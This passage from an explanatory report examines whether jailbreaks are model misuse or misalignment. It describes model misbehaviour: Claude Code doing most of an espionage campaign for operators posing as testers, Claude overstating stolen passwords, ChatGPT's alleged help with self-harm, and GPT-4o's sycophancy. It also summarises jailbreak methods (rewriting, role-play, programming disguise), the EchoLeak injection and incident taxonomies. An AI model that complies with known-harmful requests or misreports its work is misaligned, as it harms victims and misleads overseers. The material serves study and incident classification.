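The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. Before any attack, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request removed up to 91% of that accuracy, which would leave the model solving about 8%. Fine-tuning the model to undo its refusals and filling the prompt with examples of compliance both reduced accuracy only slightly. Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy, and there was no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much accuracy it removed.

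The researchers also tested a commercial model's own safeguards. They rewrote maths problems to involve subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, until Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. As a control, they wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions to check whether strange subjects alone confused the model. Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26% compared with the control. Two of the jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time.

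Attacks that barely reduced a model's performance are evidence against the idea that jailbreaks generally corrupt a model, because they left its abilities intact. Attacks that reduced performance more fit that idea better, but they may also have garbled the question. In one version of the attack, Nikolić and colleagues tried to limit this by telling the rewriting model to change only the text around the question.

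These results give the misuse view modest support, but only for some attacks. They can't show whether the model was deceived, since a skilled employee fooled by a thief may do work as good as a skilled accomplice's. Most of the tests also gave the model nothing harmful to recognise, because the forbidden subject was ordinary maths or biology.

### Whether the model recognises the harm

Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal is a more direct measure. They took harmful requests that three models had accepted and checked whether each model's activations were closer to those for harmful or harmless instructions. The table shows how often the signal classified the accepted requests as harmful.

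| How the request got through | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added string of computed text | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Ready-made jailbreak template | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| No jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

The computed strings nearly always left the harmfulness signal in place, so "knew and complied" describes those models better than "was deceived". On Llama 2, however, most of the successful persuasion prompts registered as harmless. The type of attack alone doesn't determine which description fits, because on Qwen2 the templates hid the harm more often than persuasion did.

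The bottom row complicates the claim that plain failures to refuse are the clearest cases of misalignment. Llama 3 and Qwen2 accepted many openly harmful requests that their own signals classed as harmless. The models apparently misjudged text they could read, so they resemble the false tester's chatbot in the variant where it could have recognised the lie but didn't.

The exact percentages depend on where Zhao and colleagues drew the line between harmful and harmless, and they acknowledge that a different line may work better. But the signal did not mark every request as harmful. It correctly classified between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that models had wrongly refused. When the researchers fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed.

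Chua and colleagues followed the signals into the reply. They compared three jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 and found a different pattern for each:

- A role-play attack left the harmfulness signal active and suppressed the refusal signal.
- An attack that rewrites the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, while the refusal signal stayed active.
- The programming disguise suppressed both, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one.

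The second pattern is awkward for the idea that one direction controls refusal, since the model complied with the refusal signal active.

Once the model began to answer, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for the first two attacks and weakly for the programming disguise. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content in what it is writing even when it failed to detect that the request was harmful. On this reading, the model detects the harm partway through its answer and completes the answer anyway.

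That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers found the signal for replies by comparing harmful text with harmless text, so the signal may partly reflect the subject of the text. For example, a model can represent that a paragraph is about explosives without representing that it shouldn't be writing the paragraph.

Their attempted remedy is better evidence that the information is usable. They trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals would rise together, both in the prompt and in the reply. Across four attacks, the average success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5. The training helped least against the programming disguise, which left little harmfulness signal to work with. That attack's success rate on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%.

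Ordinary refusal training on the same data also made most of the attacks less successful, but it raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests in one test from 10.9% to 23.9%. Linking the two signals reduced that rate to 3.5%, apparently because it helped the model use a distinction it could already make.

This research moderately supports the misalignment view for jailbreaks in which the harmfulness signal survives. In those cases, the model has the information but has not learned in training to act on it, which roughly meets Shah and colleagues' test of intrinsic reasons. When the signal disappears, the misuse view is stronger. The evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and Chua and colleagues have not tested closed commercial models.

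### An experiment to separate knowledge from deception

A user's false claim to be a tester is harder to study than a request for bomb-making instructions, because a signal for dangerous content would also be active for honest testers. Researchers would need a signal for whether the user has permission.

Researchers could start with sets of conversations that contain the same technical request. In one, the user admits that he plans to rob the company. In another, he claims to have permission but has already asked what the company would pay to get its data back. In a third, he tells the same lie but leaves no clue. A fourth conversation, from an honest tester, would have the same wording as the third and serve as a check, since no measure of the model should differ between the two.

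The researchers would then train a simple probe to detect a lack of permission, using other conversations in which honest and dishonest users make equally dangerous requests. They would take readings from the probe before the model answers and while it is writing. They could also ask a separate copy of the model whether the user has permission, as Zhao and colleagues asked about harm. If both measures show that the model represented the claim as false before it answered, and it helped anyway, the case would be classified as "knew and complied".

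The absence of a "no permission" signal would not be enough to show that the lie caused the model to help, since the model might also have helped someone it knew was a thief. Researchers would have to add the signal by pushing the activations along the direction for "no permission". If the model then refuses, the lie made the difference and the model's tendency to refuse was sound. If it still helps, the man did deceive it, but it would have helped him without the lie.

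The conversation with the ransom question needs one more test. The researchers could tell the model to check the user's claim, before answering, against everything he has said. If the model then notices the problem, it could have made the connection earlier but did not, which looks more like a learned tendency than a lack of skill. If it still misses the problem, it probably lacks the ability.

Directly changing a model's activations can put it into states that no real conversation would produce, and outsiders can't do it to a closed commercial model. A cruder test needs only the chat window. When a man falsely claims that a company has hired him, the researchers add a trustworthy message from the company, before the model answers, saying that it never has. In a matched conversation, the message confirms the contract, to check that the model isn't just reacting to any mention of permission.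 If the model refuses after the denial and helps after the confirmation, it was relying on the lie. If it helps in both cases, the lie doesn't explain why it helped.

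## How taxonomies, incident databases and laws assign causes

People who classify AI incidents usually work from news reports, a list of categories and a rule for choosing between them. They seldom have the kind of evidence available to a researcher with access to the model's weights, who can test whether the model recognised a user's lie before helping. When a harm has both a human and a model cause, the rule they use can determine which one they record.

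In the case of the fake security tester, some schemes attribute the theft to him, others can attribute it to the chatbot that helped him, and several provide no way to assign a cause. This section uses "misalignment" in the broad sense unless otherwise stated.

### One main cause

Perhaps the most prominent causal taxonomy, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, is that of the AI Risk Repository at MIT. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, designed it to organise risks that other people had already described. By March 2026 they had collected 1,725 of these from 74 documents. Each risk gets one label under each of three headings:

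- **Entity:** a human, an AI system or "other" causes the risk.
- **Intent:** the risk is an expected result of pursuing a goal (intentional), an unexpected one (unintentional), or "other" if the source doesn't specify.
- **Timing:** the risk occurs before deployment, after deployment, or "other" if it spans both or the source is unclear.

People now use the same headings for incidents. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, largely from the news, about harms and near harms that involve AI systems. Its MIT page defines "entity" as whatever a source presents as the main cause. "AI" covers the system's own decisions or actions, "such as generating harmful content", and "human" covers "improper use of AI systems".

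Both definitions fit the case of the false tester, since he used the chatbot improperly and it generated the code for his break-in. The definition of "AI" makes no exception for harmful content that a malicious user asked for, so a coder who follows it can attribute the theft to the chatbot, even in the variant where the chatbot could not have recognised the lie.

Coders record what the source *presents* as the main cause, so their classifications also depend on how journalists tell the story. "Thief tricks chatbot" and "Chatbot helps thief" could be headlines for the same event. Titles in the database also differ in whether their subject is a person or a bot. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists one title in which a user reportedly induced a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens, and another in which a Meta support bot reportedly enabled takeovers of Instagram accounts.

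Slattery and colleagues classify mixed causes better in their 2026 version, where "other" includes risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI rather than from either alone. The theft would fit there, but "other" also includes cases where the source was vague, so the label doesn't show that the theft had two known causes. The database's page has an earlier wording that doesn't mention interaction.

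Intent is also ambiguous, because the coder has to decide whose goal matters. The thief expected to steal the records, so the theft was intentional. But a coder who has already chosen "AI" as the entity might consider the chatbot's goal instead. If the chatbot was trying to help an honest tester, the theft was an unexpected result, and the coder would choose "unintentional". Together, the labels would make the theft look like an accident that an AI system caused by itself.

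The false tester is easier to classify under an older taxonomy, published by Roman Yampolskiy in 2016, which separates causes outside an AI system from causes inside it. Slattery and colleagues, who adapted their own taxonomy from Yampolskiy's, illustrate his with a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, which counts as an external cause, "on purpose". The false tester belongs in the same category, although this coding leaves out anything that was wrong with the model.

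### Counts by entity

A July 2026 copy of the database's page has MIT labels for 988 incidents. Atherton's incident numbers reach 1618 by the end of that month, so about 61% of incidents had labels if each number stands for one record. The table compares the labeled incidents with the risks in MIT's repository.

| Entity | Labelled incidents | Share of labelled incidents | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|---|
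| AI | 699 | 71% | 42% |
| Human | 281 | 28% | 38% |
| Other | 8 | 1% | 21% |

The gap in the bottom row is probably due largely to different coding methods, since it would be surprising if people and AI systems hardly ever caused harm together in real events. Researchers coded the risks from short descriptions, while a language model coded the incidents from news reports, under different wording.

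The database's totals for intent suggest that many of the 699 "AI" incidents also had a human cause. Of the same 988 incidents, 416 have the label "intentional". Only 289 have the label "human" (281) or "other" (8), so at least 127 of the intentional incidents must be under "AI". Some of these may involve a company that designed a system to do something harmful, and others may be scams or jailbreaks. If all 127 moved to "human", the AI share would fall from 71% to 58%.

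In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes using Claude Sonnet to produce labels for the database. The model first summarised the reports on an incident and assigned the causal and domain labels, then rated the severity of the harm in a second step. Mylius kept the reports' commentary out of the second step because it had contributed to misclassifications. The model still had that commentary when it assigned causes, so a journalist's opinion about who was to blame could have affected the causal label. Mylius advises readers to treat patterns in the data as illustrative.

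Sidhu and colleagues note that the database hosts several taxonomies, none of which has been applied to every record. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* page describes a larger set of 1,600 classified incidents on MIT's own site.

Even complete labels would not show the share of *harm* that AI systems cause, because records differ enormously in how many cases they represent. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The 12 matching records for 2025 together represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

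### Whether coders agree

Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply their taxonomies reliably. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to classify incidents from the database, has run a small pilot, described in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

Two experts read the raw reports on ten incidents and independently classified each one under five schemes. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one set of labels. The tracker's team compared those labels with the answers of eight language models.

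For the two schemes with ordered categories, the team measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.31 on severity of harm and 0.56 on level of risk under the EU AI Act. For the other three schemes, the team counted how often two raters chose the same category. The table compares the models' agreement with the settled labels to the experts' initial agreement with each other.

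| Scheme | Ratings | Models' agreement, compared with the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | 30 | Comfortably higher for all eight models |
| MIT domains | 10 | About the same for most, clearly higher for one |
| MIT subdomains | 10 | About 10 percentage points (one incident) lower for some |
| Severity of harm | 100 | As high or higher for several models |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Much lower, and worse than chance for four models |

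The team then clarified the instructions for the EU scheme, after which Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five. But the team wrote the clarifications using the same ten incidents, so they may work less well on new ones.

The pilot's causal result is weak evidence that coders agree about who caused a mixed-cause harm, because it combines ratings of entity, intent and timing. Timing is nearly always the same (97% of the labelled incidents in the database are post-deployment), so a third of the ratings needed little judgment. Only ten ratings concerned the entity, and only two of the ten incidents came from the domain of malicious actors, where most mixed-cause harms would probably be. The comparison also favours the models, because if the experts disagreed at first, a model could beat their score by matching the label they later settled on.

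### Domains, failures and harms

MIT's other taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues present the domains as types of effect, but the fourth, "malicious actors and misuse", is a type of cause. If a person orders an agent to commit a theft, the theft belongs in the fourth domain, but if a misaligned agent commits the same theft, it belongs in the seventh, which covers failures of AI systems.

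At least four subdomains fit the false tester case: cyberattacks, weaknesses that attackers exploit in AI systems, AI that acts against its designers' goals, and lack of robustness. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that domains overlap, but their coders put each risk only in the most relevant one. Most coders would probably choose cyberattacks, a label that doesn't show whether the model had a fault.

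The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has the opposite gap, because none of its parts covers the intention of a thief who lies to a chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues describe the three parts as the system's goal, the technology behind it and the technical failure that caused the harm. Coders mark each entry as "known" or "potential". They can look for a technical failure if the chatbot detected the lie or missed a clue, but there may be none to record if it had no way to detect the lie.

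Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, introduced a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that classifies harms instead of causes. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, an AI harm requires that someone experienced a harm that can be "directly linked" to a consequence of an AI system's behaviour. This test does not depend on intent, but someone applying it strictly might doubt that the link was direct in the false tester's case, because he ran the code himself.

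CSET's coders also record how autonomously the system was operating. The false tester's chatbot would get the lowest level of autonomy because it only made suggestions, which he chose to act on. An agent that he left running overnight would get the highest. This field captures part of what the person contributed, but it doesn't distinguish a thief from an honest user who follows bad advice.

A later CSET report, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), deals with causes directly, using incidents from the database to identify six ways in which AI leads to harm. CSET's *Key Takeaways From “The Mechanisms of AI Harm”* divides these into intentional ones, such as harm by design, misuse and cyberattacks, and unintentional ones, such as AI failures. The theft is plainly misuse. A fault in the chatbot would be an AI failure, but a coder who first decides that the harm was intentional may never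 consider that category.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an incident, in a passage quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms. The theft resulted from the use of a chatbot and perhaps also from a malfunction, but a coder applying this definition doesn't need to decide which mattered more. The OECD separates incidents from hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident but have not. If a filter had blocked the chatbot's answer, the attempt might have counted as a hazard, and it might also have entered the AI Incident Database as a near harm.

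The *International AI Safety Report* classifies risks rather than incidents. Its 2024 interim edition grouped them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). The theft is malicious use under this grouping. It may also be a malfunction, because the 2026 edition defines malfunctions to include departures from the developer's intention.

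### Legal definitions

Lawmakers define incidents mainly to establish when a company has to report one. In the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
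- serious harm to property or the environment

Sidhu and colleagues point out that near misses don't count. A report is due within two days for harm to infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system leads to "indirectly", so a criminal's involvement doesn't by itself exclude an event. The Act's risk-management rules similarly require providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. A provider therefore can't dismiss such misuse as entirely the user's problem, and a user who falsely claims to have permission is very foreseeable. However, the definition of a serious incident doesn't mention reasonably foreseeable misuse.

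The company's loss might still not be reportable. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the reporting duties apply to high-risk systems and to general-purpose models with systemic risk. They add that the definition leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious.

California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose ones. Its list of "critical safety incidents" has four items:

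1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

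New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition. The false tester's theft matches none of the items, because nobody was hurt and the loss was far from catastrophic.

Causes matter more in the Californian list than in the EU definition. The first item usually involves an intruder, while the third and fourth concern the model's behaviour. The fourth is close to misalignment in the narrow sense and is the only item that doesn't require harm, so a developer may have to report a model that deceived it even if no harm followed. The list doesn't seem to require a report if a jailbroken model helps a terrorist design a weapon but the police arrest him before he builds it.

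A count of the reports would include near misses from deceptive models but not from jailbreaks, which would make misalignment look relatively more common. Outsiders may be unable to count them because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, neither state's law requires developers to make the reports public.

### The same theft under eleven sets of rules

The table applies each set of rules to the false tester's theft. The last column compares the variant in which the model recognised the lie with the one in which it could not have recognised it. Some entries are judgments that another coder might make differently.

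| Rules | Coding of the theft | Does the model's knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy, database wording | AI or human; intentional or unintentional; post-deployment | Perhaps, for intent |
| MIT causal taxonomy, 2026 wording | Other; intentional; post-deployment | Perhaps, for entity |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Malicious actors and misuse | Probably not |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | A technical failure, if there was one | Yes |
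| CSET harm framework | AI harm, if the link is direct enough | No |
| CSET mechanisms | Misuse | Probably not |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | No |
| OECD | Incident, through use and perhaps malfunction | Only for "malfunction" |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Malicious use, and perhaps malfunction | Only for "malfunction" |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident, if the harm and the system qualify | No |
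| SB 53 | Not on the list | No |

The codings differ most in how they treat the thief. His role determines the classification under CSET's mechanisms, but Goals, Methods and Failures has no category for him, and MIT's "entity" label could refer to either him or the chatbot. Two careful people could therefore agree on all the facts of the theft and still disagree about whether to count it as misuse or misalignment.

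The last column is a bigger problem for the debate about misalignment. Whether the model had the information to recognise the lie is central to that debate, but it makes a clear difference under only one set of rules. A total from any of the others would combine thefts in which the model could have recognised the lie with thefts in which it could not.

### Missing prompts and logs

Coders often lack the evidence to assign causes, so better categories alone would not be enough. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that public databases depend on news reports and voluntary submissions, which usually omit what the user typed, what the model wrote as it reasoned and how the developer had set up the system. The researchers recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the system used, and make them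 available to investigators.

Each kind of record could help distinguish the variants of the false tester's story. His full messages would show whether he had asked about a ransom before he claimed to have permission. The model's written reasoning might include the conclusion that he was lying, though investigators couldn't fully rely on that reasoning. The system documentation might show that the developer had told the model to accept unverified claims. Investigators would also need the exact model version and settings to rerun the conversation and find out how often the model would have helped.

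EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an e-mail with hidden instructions to extract private data. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

Developers don't keep all of the evidence. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage. If the company discovered the theft after three months and nobody had flagged the conversation, the record might be gone. Keeping all records for longer would help investigators but reduce other users' privacy.

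The published labels barely show these gaps. Coders using an earlier CSET taxonomy in the AI Incident Database chose "unclear" for the probable intent of 24 out of 100 incidents. In the MIT labels, intent is "other" for 12 out of 988. The two sets contain different incidents, but 1% seems too low given how much of the evidence comes from news reports.

### Recording several causes

Investigators in other fields don't usually look for one main cause. Ezell and colleagues cite a system from aviation that classifies causes at four levels, from the influence of the organisation down to the unsafe act itself. They propose something similar for AI agents, with a chain of three kinds of cause:

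- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as the task, the available tools or a hidden instruction on a web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks as people do.

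This scheme separates the variants of the false tester's story better than any of the others. If the model recognised the lie and helped anyway, its decision-making failed. If it didn't connect the ransom question with his claim, its understanding failed. Ezell and colleagues also classify a model's failure to recognise a harmful request in encoded text as a failure of understanding. If the model couldn't have recognised the lie because it lacked access to the information it needed, the cause was contextual. In the first two variants, an investigator could add a system factor, such as training that rewarded helpful answers too consistently.

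The scheme fits the thief's case less well because it treats his request as part of the context, along with vague instructions and faulty tools, and has no separate entry for his intention. It is more useful for explaining why the agent behaved as it did than for identifying who wanted the harm.

The MIT tracker's team has suggested a simpler change, in which a language model scores the relevance of every category instead of choosing one. The theft would probably score high for malicious actors, while its score for AI failures could vary with the information the AI had. The team proposed this for domains, but it would also suit the "entity" heading. But scores are harder to interpret than labels. A score of 0.6 for an AI cause might mean that the AI contributed a lot, or that the classifier was unsure whether the AI contributed at all.

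Mengesha and colleagues avoid a general label by starting with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which events to count and over what period. Their question about self-harm covers every conversation in which a chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it, so they don't have to decide whether the user or the chatbot was the main cause. For break-ins, one could ask how often a model helps people break in without permission, or how many thefts of customer records involved help from AI. The false tester's theft would count towards both.

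A database could also replace "entity" with two fields, each coded "yes", "no" or "unknown". One would record whether a person intended the harm, and the other whether the model departed from its developer's intention despite having the information to follow it.

Sidhu and colleagues warn that revising categories can make old and new records hard to compare, so this change would require someone to recode the existing incidents. Many answers in the second field would be "unknown" at first. A typical news report on the false tester's theft would establish that he meant to steal the records but include little about what the chatbot had recognised. If the developer later released the logs, a coder could update the second field without changing the first.

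## Real incidents that resist a single label

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude much as the false security tester used his chatbot. The other incidents in this section are less similar to his case. In one, the user was also the victim. In another, the developer may not have minded what the model did, and in a third, an agent may have chosen its own target. Unless qualified, "misalignment" has the broad sense here.

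### Spies posing as security testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

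The hackers built a program that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The hackers chose the targets, and Claude scanned the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a hacker spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. The hackers also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

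Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, so the operators lied to it. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive tests. (In a shorter Anthropic post under the same title, the operators told Claude that *it* was an employee of such a firm.) Each small task also looked legitimate by itself.

Anthropic calls this misuse, jailbreaking and "social engineering", a term that usually describes how con artists manipulate people. "Misuse" is plainly correct, because the operators intended the harm, chose the victims and approved the most damaging steps, and Anthropic did not want any of it.

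It is harder to say whether Claude was also misaligned. Anthropic says Claude carried out the tasks without access to the wider malicious context. If that is true of every copy of Claude, the case matches the variant in which the model could not have recognised the lie, and the misalignment view doesn't apply.

But Anthropic also gives details that make this less certain. In one break-in, Claude extracted scrambled copies of users' passwords, created a hidden account for the attackers to return through, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. An honest tester might do some of this to show a client how bad a breach could be, but would have little reason to sort the client's data that way. Anthropic also says Claude kept track of its work across sessions lasting several days. Some copies of Claude may therefore have had a clue like the false tester's question about ransom.

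The hackers' program kept track of the whole attack, but each copy of Claude may have had too little information to see what was happening. Shah and colleagues' test, which depends on whether the reason for a harm was present in the system, is difficult to apply when the evidence is spread over many copies of one model. An investigator would need the logs from all of them. Anthropic has those logs, but it is also judging its own product.

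The label affected the response. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims, improved the classifiers that detect cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection, all of which are remedies for misuse. The attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, which supports the argument that monitoring can catch what a model misses. Anthropic doesn't list retraining Claude to be more sceptical of people who claim to be testers among its responses. That might have helped, since its models differ in how readily they accept such claims.

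Calling the attack "misuse" also makes it easier for Anthropic to justify releasing such models. Anthropic argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it useful to defenders. This is reasonable if the attackers' intent was the only fault, but it doesn't justify releasing a model that is too easy to fool.

Claude's one clear fault was that it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which made the attack less effective. An incident database that recorded only whether the model had malfunctioned would mark this case as a malfunction, even though the fault helped the victims.

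Ngo's argument for dropping the distinction is convincing from the perspective of the 30 targets, but less so from Anthropic's. Banning accounts makes sense when people are directing a model, but would be an odd response if the model had started the attacks itself.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and later told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from showing his family his distress, and offered to draft a suicide note. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but did not stop it.

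In its court response that November, OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*). It added that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm.

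OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused the teenager's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" (Claims Journal, same headline, 2025). In its public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI left out the misuse argument and said that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively.

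#### Two meanings of misuse

"Misuse" means something different in this lawsuit than in research on AI risk. In American product-liability law, a manufacturer may reduce or avoid liability if a customer used the product in a way the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen. Researchers who classify AI risks usually have a malicious person in mind.

The researchers' definition, read literally, might also cover a user who seeks help to harm himself. But most of the practical reasons for treating misuse as a separate category don't apply to him, because the threat of prison won't deter him and closing his account won't make him safe. His intention may also be much less settled than a thief's. The complaint quotes a message in which Adam said he wanted someone to find out and try to stop him.

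OpenAI's terms of use don't settle the question either, because they are rules for customers, not for ChatGPT.

#### What OpenAI intended

The family's lawyers focus on OpenAI's instructions to its models. They say that in 2022 ChatGPT refused to answer questions about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told ChatGPT to let users feel heard and not to change the subject or end the conversation, but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. The lawyers say that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations.

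These changes weaken the claim that the use was unforeseeable, because a company that writes instructions for conversations about suicide must expect some users to have them. They are weaker evidence about what caused Adam's death. His lawyers say his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, but a worsening illness could also explain much of that rise. There is also a decent argument against refusing outright, since someone in distress may be worse off if the chatbot ends the conversation.

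Whether this was misalignment also depends on what OpenAI intended. The family's lawyers write that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". If they are right, it did what OpenAI intended and was not misaligned with the company, however badly it served Adam. If OpenAI meant ChatGPT to protect users like him, any answers that helped him to harm himself were a failure of alignment. When OpenAI stresses its safeguards, its intentions look better, but ChatGPT's alleged behaviour looks more like a fault in the model.

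Similarly, the 100 referrals support OpenAI's claim that it had tried to protect him, but they also suggest that ChatGPT had information that he was in danger. They don't prove this, because a model can respond to an alarming phrase without connecting it to earlier messages. ChatGPT's responses in the rest of the conversations are therefore what matters. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

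A developer may also intend a tendency and still get more of it than it wanted, so "deliberate" and "unintended" might both describe it. The family's lawyers say OpenAI deliberately built "heightened sycophancy" into GPT-4o. Two weeks after Adam's death, too late to have affected him, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users far too much. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had looked beneficial separately but combined badly.

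Krueger's complaint about negligence fits this case much better than Ngo's misaligned coalition. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI cut safety testing short because it was competing with Google. If that is true, the cause they care most about is the company's decision to release the model, which neither "misuse" nor "misalignment" describes.

#### The state of the case

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court joined the Raines' lawsuit with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the request to join the cases, and the Raines opposed it.

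By July, OpenAI faced about two dozen such suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August, a different judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

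The lawyers who asked for their cases to be coordinated expected OpenAI to use the same defences in each one. A decision about what counts as misuse of ChatGPT could therefore affect many families besides the Raines.

### Sexualised images from Grok

In January 2026, users of the social network X reportedly prompted xAI's chatbot Grok to sexualise images of Renée Good, a woman who had recently been killed in Minneapolis. Atherton lists this among 11 incidents involving synthetic sexual abuse or harassment that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026.

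Users did not need to trick Grok into sexualising pictures of real people, even though such requests are openly harmful. If xAI had trained Grok to refuse them, the incident was both misuse and misalignment, because users made harmful requests and Grok failed to refuse.

But if xAI forbade such images only in its terms of use, the users misused Grok without the model departing from its training. If xAI didn't mind Grok making them, this was neither misuse nor misalignment, even though the images and the harm to the woman's family are the same. Grok would still be misaligned in both cases if the standard were whether it served society.

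The images alone wouldn't show which of these explanations was right. Ezell and colleagues describe an earlier incident, in May 2025, when a change to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation) led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who had seen only the conversations might have blamed Grok's training. To explain the sexualised images, an investigator would need to know what xAI had trained Grok to refuse, what its system prompt contained and which filters were active.

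The third view is attractive here because a regulator could apply it without first deciding whether the users or the model had caused the harm. xAI owned both Grok and X, so it could have trained the model to refuse, blocked the finished image or removed it from the network. The regulator could ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps at each of these points. Users who set out to humiliate someone would still be responsible for what they did.

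### Permission to attack

Some people ask an AI agent to hack, and it carries out a different attack from the one they wanted. This is harder to classify than theft by a jailbroken chatbot, because the person intended the hacking but may not have intended the particular harm.

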